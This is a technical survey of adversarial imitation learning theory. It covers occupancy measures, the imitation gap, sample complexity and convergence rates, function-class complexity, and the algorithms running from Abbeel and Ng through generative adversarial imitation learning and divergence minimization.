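# Sample Complexity and Convergence Rates of Adversarial Imitation Learning, and How Regularization Changes Them

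## What is being counted: demonstrations, episodes and the imitation gap

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded behavior, without seeing a score for its own attempts. It suits tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe with a formula. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, list autonomous driving, helicopter flight and game playing as applications. Training a language model to continue text has the same structure.

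Adversarial imitation learning methods train a learner to copy an expert through a game between two parts of the algorithm. The reward player searches for a reward function, a rule that assigns points to actions, under which the expert scores much higher than the learner. The policy player then adjusts the learner's behavior to raise its score under that function. Once the expert no longer outscores the learner under any permitted reward function, the learner performs as well as the expert on every task those functions can describe.

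These methods use expert demonstrations and trial runs of the learner, and their sample complexity is how many of each suffice for a given accuracy. Practical versions also penalize extreme choices by either player, which is called regularization. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a penalized version of the game, halving the error requires only about twice as much data of either kind, whereas the general worst-case bounds for the unpenalized game require four times as much. How much this result would help ordinary imitation depends on exactly what the bounds count.

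### The decision process and the occupancy measure

The standard model of the task is the finite-horizon (or episodic) Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a horizon H, and transition probabilities Pₕ(s′ | s, a) and reward functions rₕ(s, a) for each step h from 1 to H. An episode begins in a starting state. At each step the agent observes the state, takes an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to the next state according to Pₕ. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action but on nothing earlier. A policy π gives the probability πₕ(a | s) of taking action a in state s at step h, and its value V(π; r) is the expected total reward over the H steps.

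The later bounds all rest on a second description of a policy. Its occupancy measure dₕ^π(s, a) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected reward at step h is then an average of rₕ(s, a) with these probabilities as weights, and adding up the steps gives a formula that Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, call the dual form of the policy value:

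V(π; r) = Σₕ Σ₍s,a₎ dₕ^π(s, a) · rₕ(s, a) = Σₕ ⟨dₕ^π, rₕ⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products. The policy and the transition probabilities affect the value only through the occupancy measure. Policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including an unknown one, and policies with similar occupancy measures earn similar returns.

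For example, suppose a robot acts for two steps. At step 1 it goes left or right, and going right takes it to a room with a box. At step 2 it can pick up the box. The expert always goes right and then picks up the box with probability 0.9. The learner goes right with probability 0.8 and, once in the room, picks up the box with probability 0.5. At step 2 the pair "in the room, pick up" has occupancy 0.9 for the expert and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the learner. If only a pick-up earns a reward, and that reward is one point, the learner earns 0.5 points less than the expert on average.

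### The imitation gap

The learner does not know the reward, so adversarial methods measure imitation by the worst case over a reward class R, the set of reward functions from which the reward player may choose. Writing π^E for the expert's policy and dₕ^E for its occupancy measure, the imitation gap of a policy π is

Gap(π) = max over r in R of [V(π^E; r) − V(π; r)] = max over r in R of Σₕ ⟨dₕ^E − dₕ^π, rₕ⟩

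In the robot example, a reward of one point for going right gives a difference of 0.2, and a reward for picking up the box gives 0.5. A class that contains only these two functions has a gap of 0.5. If it also contains their sum, the gap rises to 0.7. No reward function with values between 0 and 1 can give a larger difference here, because 0.7 is the total variation distance between the two occupancy measures (half the sum of their absolute differences), added over the steps. A larger class makes the test stricter, but it also gives the reward player more ways to fit chance differences in the data rather than real ones.

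If the true reward lies in R, the gap is an upper bound on how far the learner falls short of the expert on the actual task. Some authors, including Xu and colleagues, use "imitation gap" to mean only the shortfall under the true reward. Both definitions compare the learner with the expert rather than with the best possible policy, so a learner that perfectly imitates a mediocre expert has a gap of zero.

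### Two budgets

The learner has N demonstrations instead of direct access to the expert's occupancy measure. Each demonstration is a full trajectory of states and actions that the expert generated independently of the others. For any given reward function, the average total reward over these trajectories estimates the expert's value. The learner also runs K episodes of its own policies and records the resulting trajectories, again without reward feedback. *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the required N the expert sample complexity and the required K the interaction complexity.

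Each demonstration takes an expert's time, and for a task such as helicopter flight the expert is a trained pilot. An episode takes one run of the learner's policy, in a simulator or on a machine, and nobody has to grade it. Episodes on a physical robot still take time and cause wear, so K matters too, but in many applications a thousand more episodes are easier to obtain than ten more demonstrations. Experiments that Xu and colleagues cite in their 2022 paper show why it is attractive to use more episodes and fewer demonstrations. On simulated locomotion tasks of 1,000 steps, adversarial methods such as generative adversarial imitation learning, a 2016 method that uses neural networks, nearly matched the expert after a single demonstration.

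Demonstrations are also the learner's only source of information about what the expert does, while episodes show how the environment responds, including to actions the expert never took. The learner reuses the same N demonstrations in every round of the game, so a chance error in them does not average out as K grows. A guarantee therefore usually has separate requirements on N and K, or a sum of two error terms such as 1/N + 1/K.

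"Interaction" has several meanings in this literature. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, distinguish a learner that has only a dataset, a learner that also knows the transition probabilities, and a learner that can query the expert during learning. With known transitions, the learner can calculate its own occupancy measure, so K is irrelevant. Querying the expert is a separate and more demanding form of access. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use "on-policy interaction" only for this form, in which the learner runs its policy and the expert labels the states it reaches. In the adversarial setting, the learner cannot query the expert during the K episodes.

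### Behavior cloning and compounding errors

Behavior cloning, the natural alternative to the adversarial approach, sets K to zero. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with the recorded states as inputs and the recorded actions as labels. In its simplest form it picks, from a class Π of candidate policies, the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded actions. A common variant minimizes the logarithmic loss, which means picking the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability.

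Behavior cloning's traditional weakness is that the learner trains on states the expert visits but must act in states it reaches itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make as many as H²ε mistakes over H steps on its own. Rajaraman and colleagues give a short derivation. The first error falls at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the learner is lost from then on, it forfeits the remaining H − t + 1 steps, and summing over t gives an expected loss at most of order min{H, H²ε}. With ε = 0.001, the expected loss is about 4.9 steps for H = 100 and about 18.8 for H = 200, nearly four times as many for a task twice as long. The calculation assumes that the learner never recovers, and Foster and colleagues have since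 shown that behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss often does better than this account suggests.

### Slow and fast rates

In most bounds in this field, the error falls as either C/√n (the slow rate) or C/n (the fast rate), where n is the number of samples, whether demonstrations or episodes, and C collects everything that does not depend on n. Reaching error ε therefore takes C²/ε² samples at the slow rate and C/ε at the fast rate, so halving the error requires four times the data at the slow rate and twice the data at the fast rate. With C = 1, an error of 0.1 takes 100 samples at the slow rate and 10 at the fast rate, and an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 and 100 respectively.

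The sample size at which a faster rate gives a smaller error depends on the constants. An error of 30/n is smaller than one of 1/√n only after 900 samples, so a fast rate with a large constant may give no advantage at practical sample sizes. The tilde in Õ(1/ε) or Õ(1/ε²) means that logarithmic factors have been dropped. Some guarantees concern the average error over random datasets, while others hold with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen failure probability δ.

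We expect slow rates from averaging because the average of n independent measurements fluctuates around the true value by order 1/√n. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε therefore takes about 1/ε² tosses. A learner that estimates the expert's value by averaging over demonstrations has the same order of error.

Fast rates need some extra structure, and the best-known source of it is a deterministic expert, which always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. If a candidate policy disagrees with such an expert somewhere along a trajectory with probability ε, it matches the expert in all N independent demonstrations with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Among M candidates, the probability that any candidate with a disagreement probability of at least ε matches every demonstration is at most M·e^(−εN), which is at most δ once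 N reaches log(M/δ)/ε. The required N grows as 1/ε because a single disagreement rules out a candidate.

A stochastic expert randomizes among actions, so a single observed action rarely rules out a candidate policy, and the learner has to compare frequencies. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the estimated action frequencies in a state approach the true ones only at a rate of √(|A|/N), where |A| is the number of actions. They also show that, even with a stochastic expert, the return can converge faster than the frequencies do when the states are few enough to list in a table. The environment may be random whether the expert is deterministic or stochastic.

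### The scale of the reward

Papers set different limits on rewards, and this changes the power of H in their bounds. Xu and colleagues (2022, 2024) cap the reward at each step at 1, so an episode can earn up to H. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) caps the total reward over an episode at 1. Zhou and colleagues let the reward at each step range from −1 to 1.

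Dividing all rewards by H converts a bound for capped steps into one for capped totals. A gap of Hε becomes a gap of ε, so the converted bound has Hε wherever the original bound had ε. A slow bound of H²C/ε² demonstrations becomes C/ε², and a fast bound of H²|S|/ε, where |S| is the number of states, becomes H|S|/ε. The same result can therefore be independent of the horizon under one convention and grow with its square under the other.

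The conversion also makes the older results look stronger than they are. Dividing by H produces only reward functions that give at most 1/H at each step, whereas a cap on the total also allows a reward of 1 at a single step, as in a reasoning problem where only the final answer counts. For that task, the older bound applies without any division and keeps all its factors of H. So when the converted rates are equal, a theorem proved directly for capped totals is stronger.

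### Function classes and their size

If there are few enough states, a learner can use a table to store a separate number for each state and action, and bounds grow with |S|. There are far too many possible camera images or robot poses for a table, so function approximation replaces it with a class of functions whose parameters are shared across states and actions, such as linear functions of d features or neural networks. A method may use one class for rewards, one for policies and one for Q-functions. The Q-function of a policy gives the expected total reward from step h onward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

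Theorems about such methods assume that the classes are rich enough to contain the true object the algorithm is trying to find, a condition called realizability. This object is the expert's policy for behavior cloning and the true reward for the reward player. A learner that plans against changing rewards needs a stronger assumption, and Xu and colleagues (2024) require the Q-function class F to contain the optimal Q-function for every reward in R.

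They also assume Bellman completeness. Many planning methods work backward from the last step: they take an estimate f of the Q-function at step h + 1 and fit the estimate for step h to the target

(Tₕf)(s, a) = rₕ(s, a) + E[max over a′ of f(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the next state s′. Bellman completeness requires the class for step h to contain this target for every f in the class for step h + 1 and every reward in R. Without it, each backward step can add an error that no amount of data removes. Realizability is easy to satisfy in principle, since a larger class still contains whatever the smaller one did. Completeness is different, because every function added at step h + 1 creates new targets that the class at step h must contain, and the environment determines what those targets look like. Viano and colleagues accordingly treat completeness as a hidden restriction on the dynamics.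 The class of all functions always satisfies it, which is why tabular results do not mention it, but avoiding a class of that size was the reason for using function approximation.

Richer classes need more data, and the covering number measures this richness. The κ-covering number of a class is the smallest number of its functions such that every function in the class lies within κ of one of them at every input. Its logarithm enters the bounds for the same reason that log M appeared in the calculation for deterministic experts. An estimate has to be right for all M candidates at once, and the failure probabilities add up.

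For the class of linear functions f(x) = ⟨θ, φ(x)⟩, with d known features φ(x) and a parameter vector θ of bounded length, a grid over the possible θ with spacing proportional to κ has on the order of (1/κ)^d points. The logarithm of the covering number is therefore of order d·log(1/κ), and the number of samples grows with this logarithm. With d = 10 and κ = 0.01, the grid has, up to constants, 10²⁰ points, and the logarithm is about 46.

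Covering numbers suffice when the data come from a fixed distribution. A learner that explores chooses its own data, and it can keep encountering inputs that its past observations don't help it predict. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced the eluder dimension for this situation in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. An input is ε-dependent on earlier inputs if any two functions in the class that are close on the earlier inputs (the square root of their summed squared differences is at most ε) also differ by at most ε on the new one. Otherwise it is ε-independent. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of those before it. The name refers to an imaginary opponent who tries to keep showing the learner poorly understood inputs for as long as possible.

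For linear functions, the definition is close to ordinary linear independence. Observations in d independent directions determine the values everywhere else, and allowing for approximation gives an eluder dimension of order d·log(1/ε). Both measures are therefore of order d for linear classes, up to logarithmic factors.

The eluder dimension can also be far larger than the logarithm of the covering number. Russo and Van Roy consider n functions on n inputs, each equal to 1 at a single input and 0 elsewhere. With a million inputs, the logarithm of the covering number is about 14, but the eluder dimension is a million, because a learner looking for the one special input may have to try nearly all of them. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, prove that the eluder dimension can also be very large for the rectified linear unit, the basic unit of many neural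 networks, which outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. With d inputs and parameters of length at most B, the eluder dimension is at least (B/4ε)^(d/2), which is ten billion for d = 20 and B/ε = 40. A bound in terms of the eluder dimension can therefore hold for "general" function classes and still be useless for an ordinary neural network. However, a large eluder dimension does not prove that learning is hard, since such bounds are sometimes loose.

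Zhou and colleagues use a smoothed variant, the generalized eluder dimension. For each input in a sequence of K, they divide two functions' squared disagreement on that input by the sum of their squared disagreements on the earlier inputs plus a constant λ, choosing the pair of functions in the class that makes this ratio largest. The dimension is the largest possible sum of these ratios, each capped at 1, over all such sequences. The ordinary eluder dimension bounds it from above, up to logarithmic factors and terms that depend on λ.

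In the 2024 bounds of Xu and colleagues, the required number of demonstrations grows with the logarithm of the covering number of the reward class. The required number of episodes grows with the logarithms of the covering numbers of both the reward class and the Q-function class, multiplied by a quantity related to the eluder dimension. This factor appears only in the bound on episodes because only the episodes involve exploration.

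## From matching features to a game between policy and reward (2004 to 2016)

The imitation gap is a maximum over a class of reward functions, and the first bounds came from a class for which this maximum is easy to calculate. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered rewards that are weighted sums of k known state features. In a driving task, the features might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. A designer can list such features without knowing how a good driver trades them off. The reward is R(s) = w · φ(s), where the unknown weights w express this trade-off, each feature φᵢ(s) lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1.

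The three main papers of this period use a model without a fixed last step, in which a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. These factors add up to 1/(1 − γ), which replaces the horizon H and equals 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

### Matching feature expectations

When the reward is linear in the features, so is the value of a policy: V(π) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) is the expected discounted sum of the feature vectors along a trajectory. Abbeel and Ng call these k numbers the feature expectations. They do the work of the full occupancy measure, which has one entry for every state and action. If the learner's feature expectations lie within Euclidean distance ε of the expert's, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

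|w · μ(π) − w · μ^E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ^E‖₂ ≤ ε

for every permitted w. The learner therefore never has to find out which weights the expert had in mind.

The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin. A planner then computes the best policy for that reward and adds it to the list. The process stops when the margin is at most ε. Some mixture of the policies on the list then resembles the expert, even if no single policy does. The learner draws one policy at random for each whole episode, so the mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of those on the list. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)). They assumed a planner that can solve the decision process for any given reward, so their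 analysis does not account for the number of episodes.

It does have a budget of demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner comes within ε of the expert if

N ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

The short proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages. After multiplication by 1 − γ, the discounted total of each feature lies between 0 and 1, so the mean of N independent totals misses the true value by more than τ with probability at most 2e^(−2τ²N). The probability that any of the k features misses by this much is at most k times as large. If no feature misses by more than ε/(2√k) in the original units, the Euclidean error is at most ε/2, which leaves the other half of ε for the algorithm's stopping margin. Solving for N gives the bound. The slow rate comes from averaging, and the factor k comes from converting an error per feature into a Euclidean distance.

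Abbeel and Ng's experiments needed far less data than this. In one, an agent moved around a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature for each region. For an error of a tenth of the largest possible value and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations, but a few were enough to approach the expert's performance. In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced all five. These were small problems, and the researchers picked the final policy for the driving task by inspection.

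### The same task as a zero-sum game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, recast the task as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The reward player chooses nonnegative feature weights that add up to 1, and the policy player chooses a mixture of deterministic policies. The payoff to the policy player is the learner's value minus the expert's:

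v* = max over mixtures ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ^E]

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, swapping the maximum and minimum does not change v*. Therefore v* is at least zero, because for any fixed reward, the best policy does at least as well as the expert.

The game can be written as a payoff table with a row for each feature and a column for each deterministic policy. With only ten states and four actions, the table has more than a million columns. Syed and Schapire avoided writing it out by using multiplicative weights, an online algorithm for repeated games. Each feature starts with weight 1. In every round, the planner computes the best policy for the current weighted reward, and the reward player then multiplies the weight of feature i by β^(Gᵢ), where β is a constant below 1 and Gᵢ is the learner's lead over the expert on that feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Features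 on which the learner is ahead therefore lose weight relative to those on which it lags. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs an equal mixture of all T policies.

Its value is at least V(π^E) + v* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

T ≥ 9 log k/(2(ε′(1 − γ))²) and N ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where ε′ is ε/3 if planning is exact and the demonstrations are long enough for truncation not to matter. In the example with 64 features, about 14,000 demonstrations now suffice. The factor k has gone because weights that add up to 1 can never magnify the largest error on a single feature, so there is no need to convert to a Euclidean distance. Syed and Schapire believed that the same analysis would work for the older algorithm, and they did not count the smaller N as an advantage of their own. They did claim the reduction in rounds, from order k log k to log k, and each round saved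 is a planning problem that nobody has to solve.

The game also allows the learner to beat the expert. Nonnegative weights mean the designer has specified which features are good. If some policy does better than the expert on all of them, v* is positive. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, an expert who drove fast and ignored traffic had 1.1 collisions per second. The 2004 algorithm matched that figure, while the new one drove equally fast with 0.5. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative, which forces v* to zero and returns the algorithm to imitating the expert.

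### Why two low-regret players imitate well

The multiplicative-weights argument extends to any pair of online algorithms. An algorithm's regret after K rounds is how much worse it did than the best fixed choice in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than K, so that its average regret goes to zero. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) proves, in the finite-horizon setting, that low regret for both algorithms yields a good imitator. The proof below follows theirs with one simplification.

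Let π⁽ᵏ⁾ and r⁽ᵏ⁾ be the policy and reward in round k, and d⁽ᵏ⁾ the occupancy measure of π⁽ᵏ⁾. Let d̂^E be the estimate of the expert's occupancy measure from the N demonstrations, that is, the fraction of them in which the expert was in state s and took action a at step h. The brackets ⟨d, r⟩ now include the sum over steps. The proof uses three quantities:

- the reward player's regret, Reg_r = max over r in R of Σₖ ⟨d̂^E − d⁽ᵏ⁾, r⟩ − Σₖ ⟨d̂^E − d⁽ᵏ⁾, r⁽ᵏ⁾⟩
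- the policy player's regret, Reg_π = max over π of Σₖ [V(π; r⁽ᵏ⁾) − V(π⁽ᵏ⁾; r⁽ᵏ⁾)]
- the estimation error, ε_E = max over r in R of |⟨d^E − d̂^E, r⟩|

Let π̄ be the averaged policy, which draws one of the K policies with equal probability at the start of an episode and keeps to it. The claim is that

Gap(π̄) ≤ Reg_r/K + Reg_π/K + 2ε_E

The occupancy measure of π̄ is the average of the d⁽ᵏ⁾, so its imitation gap is

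Gap(π̄) = max over r in R of (1/K) Σₖ ⟨d^E − d⁽ᵏ⁾, r⟩

Replacing d^E by its estimate d̂^E changes this by at most ε_E. The definition of Reg_r then allows us to replace the best fixed reward by the rewards that the reward player actually chose:

Gap(π̄) ≤ (1/K) Σₖ ⟨d̂^E − d⁽ᵏ⁾, r⁽ᵏ⁾⟩ + Reg_r/K + ε_E

Every r⁽ᵏ⁾ belongs to R, so going back from d̂^E to d^E costs at most another ε_E. What remains of the sum is

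(1/K) Σₖ [V(π^E; r⁽ᵏ⁾) − V(π⁽ᵏ⁾; r⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Reg_π compares the learner with the best fixed policy, and the expert's policy is a fixed policy, so this average is at most Reg_π/K, which completes the proof. The round-by-round comparison does not require the convex reward class that Shani and colleagues need to compare the learner with the expert under the average of all the rewards.

The demonstrations alone determine ε_E. For a class of M reward functions whose totals lie between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality gives ε_E ≤ H√(log(2M/δ)/(2N)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The policy player's regret depends on the number of episodes, since a learner that does not know the dynamics must explore to find which policies earn a high reward (a later section covers how). The reward player's updates require an estimate of how often the learner visits each state and action, so the estimation error in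 its term also depends on the number of episodes.

Standard online algorithms have regret of order √K. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this order for a reward player that uses linear rewards, takes a small gradient step each round, and then projects back into the class. If the policy player's regret is also of order √K, the gap is of order 1/√K + 1/√N, which is the slow rate in both K and N. A faster rate in one does not change the other term.

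Later work still starts from this split. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) applies it to the shortfall under the true reward, and Zhou and colleagues apply it to the penalized game. Li and colleagues also use it, but they bound the estimation error with Bernstein's inequality, which gives a smaller bound when the returns vary little.

The game also limits how much errors compound. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) showed that if the players come within ε of equilibrium, with payoffs measured per step, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert over H steps is at most of order εH. The shortfall reaches this order in an example where a single wrong action sends the learner over a cliff for the rest of the episode. In a game that compares actions only in the states the expert visited, as behavior cloning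 does, the corresponding order is εH², because the comparison leaves out the bottom of the cliff, where a reward function could penalize the learner.

### Three rounds by hand

Suppose the expert in the previous section's box-lifting robot example always goes right and picks up the box with probability 0.75. The learner has three demonstrations, two of which show a pick-up. Each reward in the class is a weighted average of two functions, one that gives a point for picking up the box and one that gives a point for standing next to it without picking it up. Going left earns nothing under any of these rewards, so the planner always goes right.

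The expert's estimated value from the demonstrations is 2/3 under the first reward function and 1/3 under the second. After each round, the reward player multiplies each function's weight by 2^d, where d is the expert's estimated value minus the learner's value under that function, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. This is the multiplicative-weights update, with base 2 chosen for convenience.

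| Round | Weight on "pick up" | Weight on "leave" | Planner's choice | Learner's value | Expert's estimated value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | pick up (tie) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.386 | 0.614 | leave | 0.614 | 0.462 |
| 3 | 0.614 | 0.386 | pick up | 0.614 | 0.538 |

In round 1 the learner picks up the box more often than the demonstrations do, so the weight on "pick up" is multiplied by 2^(−1/3) and the weight on "leave" by 2^(1/3). In round 2 the planner chooses the action with the larger weight and leaves the box, so it now picks up the box less often than the demonstrations do. After round 3 the weights are equal again, and the cycle repeats.

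The averaged policy picks up the box two times out of three, as in the demonstrations. Over the three rounds, the learner earned 1.727 points and the best fixed policy would have earned 1.5, so the learner's regret is −0.227. This regret can be negative because the planner chooses its policy after each reward is set. The expert's estimated lead over the three rounds totals zero under any fixed reward in the class, but −0.227 under the rewards played, so the reward player's regret is 0.227. The two regrets sum to zero, leaving only the estimation error.

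That error is 0.75 − 0.667 = 0.083, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 0.167, and the true gap is 0.083. More rounds would keep the average close to two thirds, and only more demonstrations could move it toward 0.75. The average also has a smaller true gap than the last policy, which always picks up the box and has a gap of 0.25.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Both early algorithms solve a complete planning problem in every round, and both depend on hand-picked features. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed these requirements with neural networks for the policy and the reward. They started from a game in which the reward can be any function of state and action. To keep the reward player from fitting noise, they subtracted a convex penalty ψ(r), the regularizer. They also gave the policy player a bonus for its causal entropy H(π),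 the expected discounted sum of −log π(a | s) along a trajectory, which is large when the policy keeps several actions likely in each state. Writing ρ for the discounted occupancy measure, and using rewards where Ho and Ermon use costs, the game is

min over π of max over r of ⟨ρ^E − ρ^π, r⟩ − ψ(r) − H(π)

The reward appears only in the first two terms. Their maximum over r is, by definition, the convex conjugate of ψ at the point ρ^E − ρ^π, where

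ψ*(x) = max over r of [⟨x, r⟩ − ψ(r)]

The policy player therefore minimizes ψ*(ρ^E − ρ^π) − H(π). Choosing a penalty on the reward means choosing how to quantify the difference between the two occupancy measures.

Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward from the expert's behavior and then finding the best policy for it leads to the same policy as the direct minimization. The two procedures differ in whether the maximum or the minimum comes first. The order makes no difference because the objective is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in the reward, and the occupancy measures form a compact convex set. The entropy term makes the objective strictly convex in the occupancy measure, so there is only one solution.

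With a constant ψ, the conjugate is infinite unless the occupancy measures are equal, so the learner must match the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon rejected this because a finite dataset leaves out most states and actions, and a learner that matched it exactly could never visit them. If ψ is zero inside a class R and infinite outside it, the conjugate is the imitation gap over R, which gives the methods of 2004 and 2007 with an added entropy bonus.

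Their own choice allows any positive reward and averages a penalty over the expert's states and actions:

ψ_GA(r) = E over ρ^E of [r − log(1 − e^(−r))]

The penalty grows without limit as the reward for something the expert does approaches zero. In the game, the expert's average reward cancels against the first term of the penalty, which leaves Σ [ρ^E log(1 − e^(−r)) − ρ^π r]. Substituting D = e^(−r), a number between 0 and 1, turns this into

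Σ [ρ^E(s, a) log(1 − D(s, a)) + ρ^π(s, a) log D(s, a)]

This is the standard objective for training a classifier, with D(s, a) as the estimated probability that a state and action came from the learner. The reward player is now a discriminator, and the policy's reward is −log D. The best classifier is D = ρ^π/(ρ^π + ρ^E). If the occupancy measures are scaled to sum to 1, substituting this D into the objective gives twice their Jensen-Shannon divergence minus 2 log 2. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of p from q is Σ p log(p/q). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, and it is zero only if the two are equal.

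In the first robot example of the previous section, the pair "in the room, pick up" has occupancy 0.9 for the expert and 0.4 for the learner. The best classifier gives it D = 0.4/1.3 = 0.31, which is a reward of 1.18. Leaving the box has occupancy 0.1 for the expert and 0.4 for the learner, so its reward is 0.22. Going left, which the expert never does, gets a reward of zero.

The practical algorithm alternates between a gradient step for the discriminator and a policy step whose size is limited in KL divergence. Ho and Ermon gave no bound on the number of demonstrations or episodes. They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks against behavior cloning and neural-network versions of the 2004 and 2007 methods. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose expert scored 3,571, the new method scored 3,614 with four demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each, while behavior cloning scored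 51. On a humanoid with 376 observed quantities, the new method matched the expert with 80 demonstrations, while behavior cloning reached about 60 percent of the expert's score with 240. Behavior cloning did better on Reacher, an arm-reaching task.

Training required a great deal of interaction, with 25 million state-action pairs on Hopper and 75 million on the humanoid. Ho and Ermon reported that this was comparable to the amount needed to train the experts from the true reward. The experiments provide little evidence about the entropy bonus because Ho and Ermon used it only on Reacher, where a small bonus helped somewhat with four demonstrations.

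The older reward classes did badly on some tasks. On Ant, a four-legged robot, both scored below a random policy. Ho and Ermon attributed these results to the restriction to linear rewards, but Shani and colleagues later found that linear rewards did almost as well as neural ones on tasks from the same simulator, with ten demonstrations and a different training procedure. The features or the optimization may therefore also have contributed to the poor scores.

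### The reward class decides the distance

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, generalized the construction to all f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of p from q is Σ q · f(p/q), and both KL and Jensen-Shannon are special cases. Their penalty, in terms of costs c = −r, is ψ(c) = E over ρ^E of [f*(c) − c], where f* is the conjugate of f. The terms in ρ^E · c cancel as before, and the reward player maximizes

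Σ ρ^E · [(ρ^π/ρ^E) · c − f*(c)]

For each state and action, the largest value of the bracket is f(ρ^π/ρ^E), so the sum is the f-divergence of the learner's occupancy measure from the expert's.

The distances can differ widely for the same learner. The table compares them at step 2 of the first robot example, where the expert's occupancies are 0.9 (pick up), 0.1 (leave) and 0 (on the left), and the learner's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. For the two older methods, we assume one feature for each of the three possibilities.

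| Rewards allowed | Distance minimized | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All functions between 0 and 1 | Total variation | 0.50 |
| Weight vectors of length at most 1 (Abbeel and Ng) | Euclidean distance | 0.62 |
| Nonnegative weights that add up to 1 (Syed and Schapire) | Largest single shortfall | 0.50 |
| Positive functions with penalty ψ_GA (Ho and Ermon) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.17 |
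| f-divergence penalty with f(u) = u log u (Ghasemipour and colleagues) | KL divergence of learner from expert | infinite |

The last value is infinite because the learner sometimes goes left and the expert never does. The KL divergence in the opposite direction is 0.59. Behavior cloning also minimizes a KL divergence of the expert from the learner, but only between the action probabilities in states the expert visits. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether adversarial methods need fewer demonstrations because of the direction of the divergence or because they match the states the expert visits. They concluded that matching states contributes most.

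A distance that looks natural for known distributions can be a poor one to estimate from samples. If states are continuous, two finite samples from the same distribution will almost never share a point. An unrestricted classifier can then tell them apart perfectly, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the samples takes its maximum value even though the distributions are identical. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, therefore analyzed the distance that a limited class of discriminators can detect, which is the imitation gap over that class up to scale. (With all functions whose slope is at most 1, it is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one distribution must move its mass to become the other.)

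Xu, Li and Yu also bounded the lost reward in terms of divergence. If one of the common f-divergences between learner and expert is at most ε, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most of order √ε/(1 − γ). This bound is linear in the effective horizon, but because of the square root, even if the divergence falls at the fast rate of 1/n, the shortfall is only guaranteed to fall as 1/√n. A quadratic penalty on the reward leads to the same square root because its conjugate is a squared distance.

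## Penalties in practice and the first convergence proofs (2016 to 2024)

A classifier that perfectly separates two finite samples is a poor measure of distance and a poor source of reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning, the policy's reward is −log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner. If the discriminator becomes so accurate that D is at least 0.999 for everything the learner does, every reward lies between 0 and about 0.001. A nearly correct policy then receives almost the same reward as a very bad one, so the learner has almost no signal for improving its policy.

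With few demonstrations, a discriminator reaches this accuracy easily. The four Hopper demonstrations in Ho and Ermon's experiment contain about 200 state-action pairs, which a neural network can memorize. The rewards from a discriminator that has memorized them reflect incidental details of those demonstrations.

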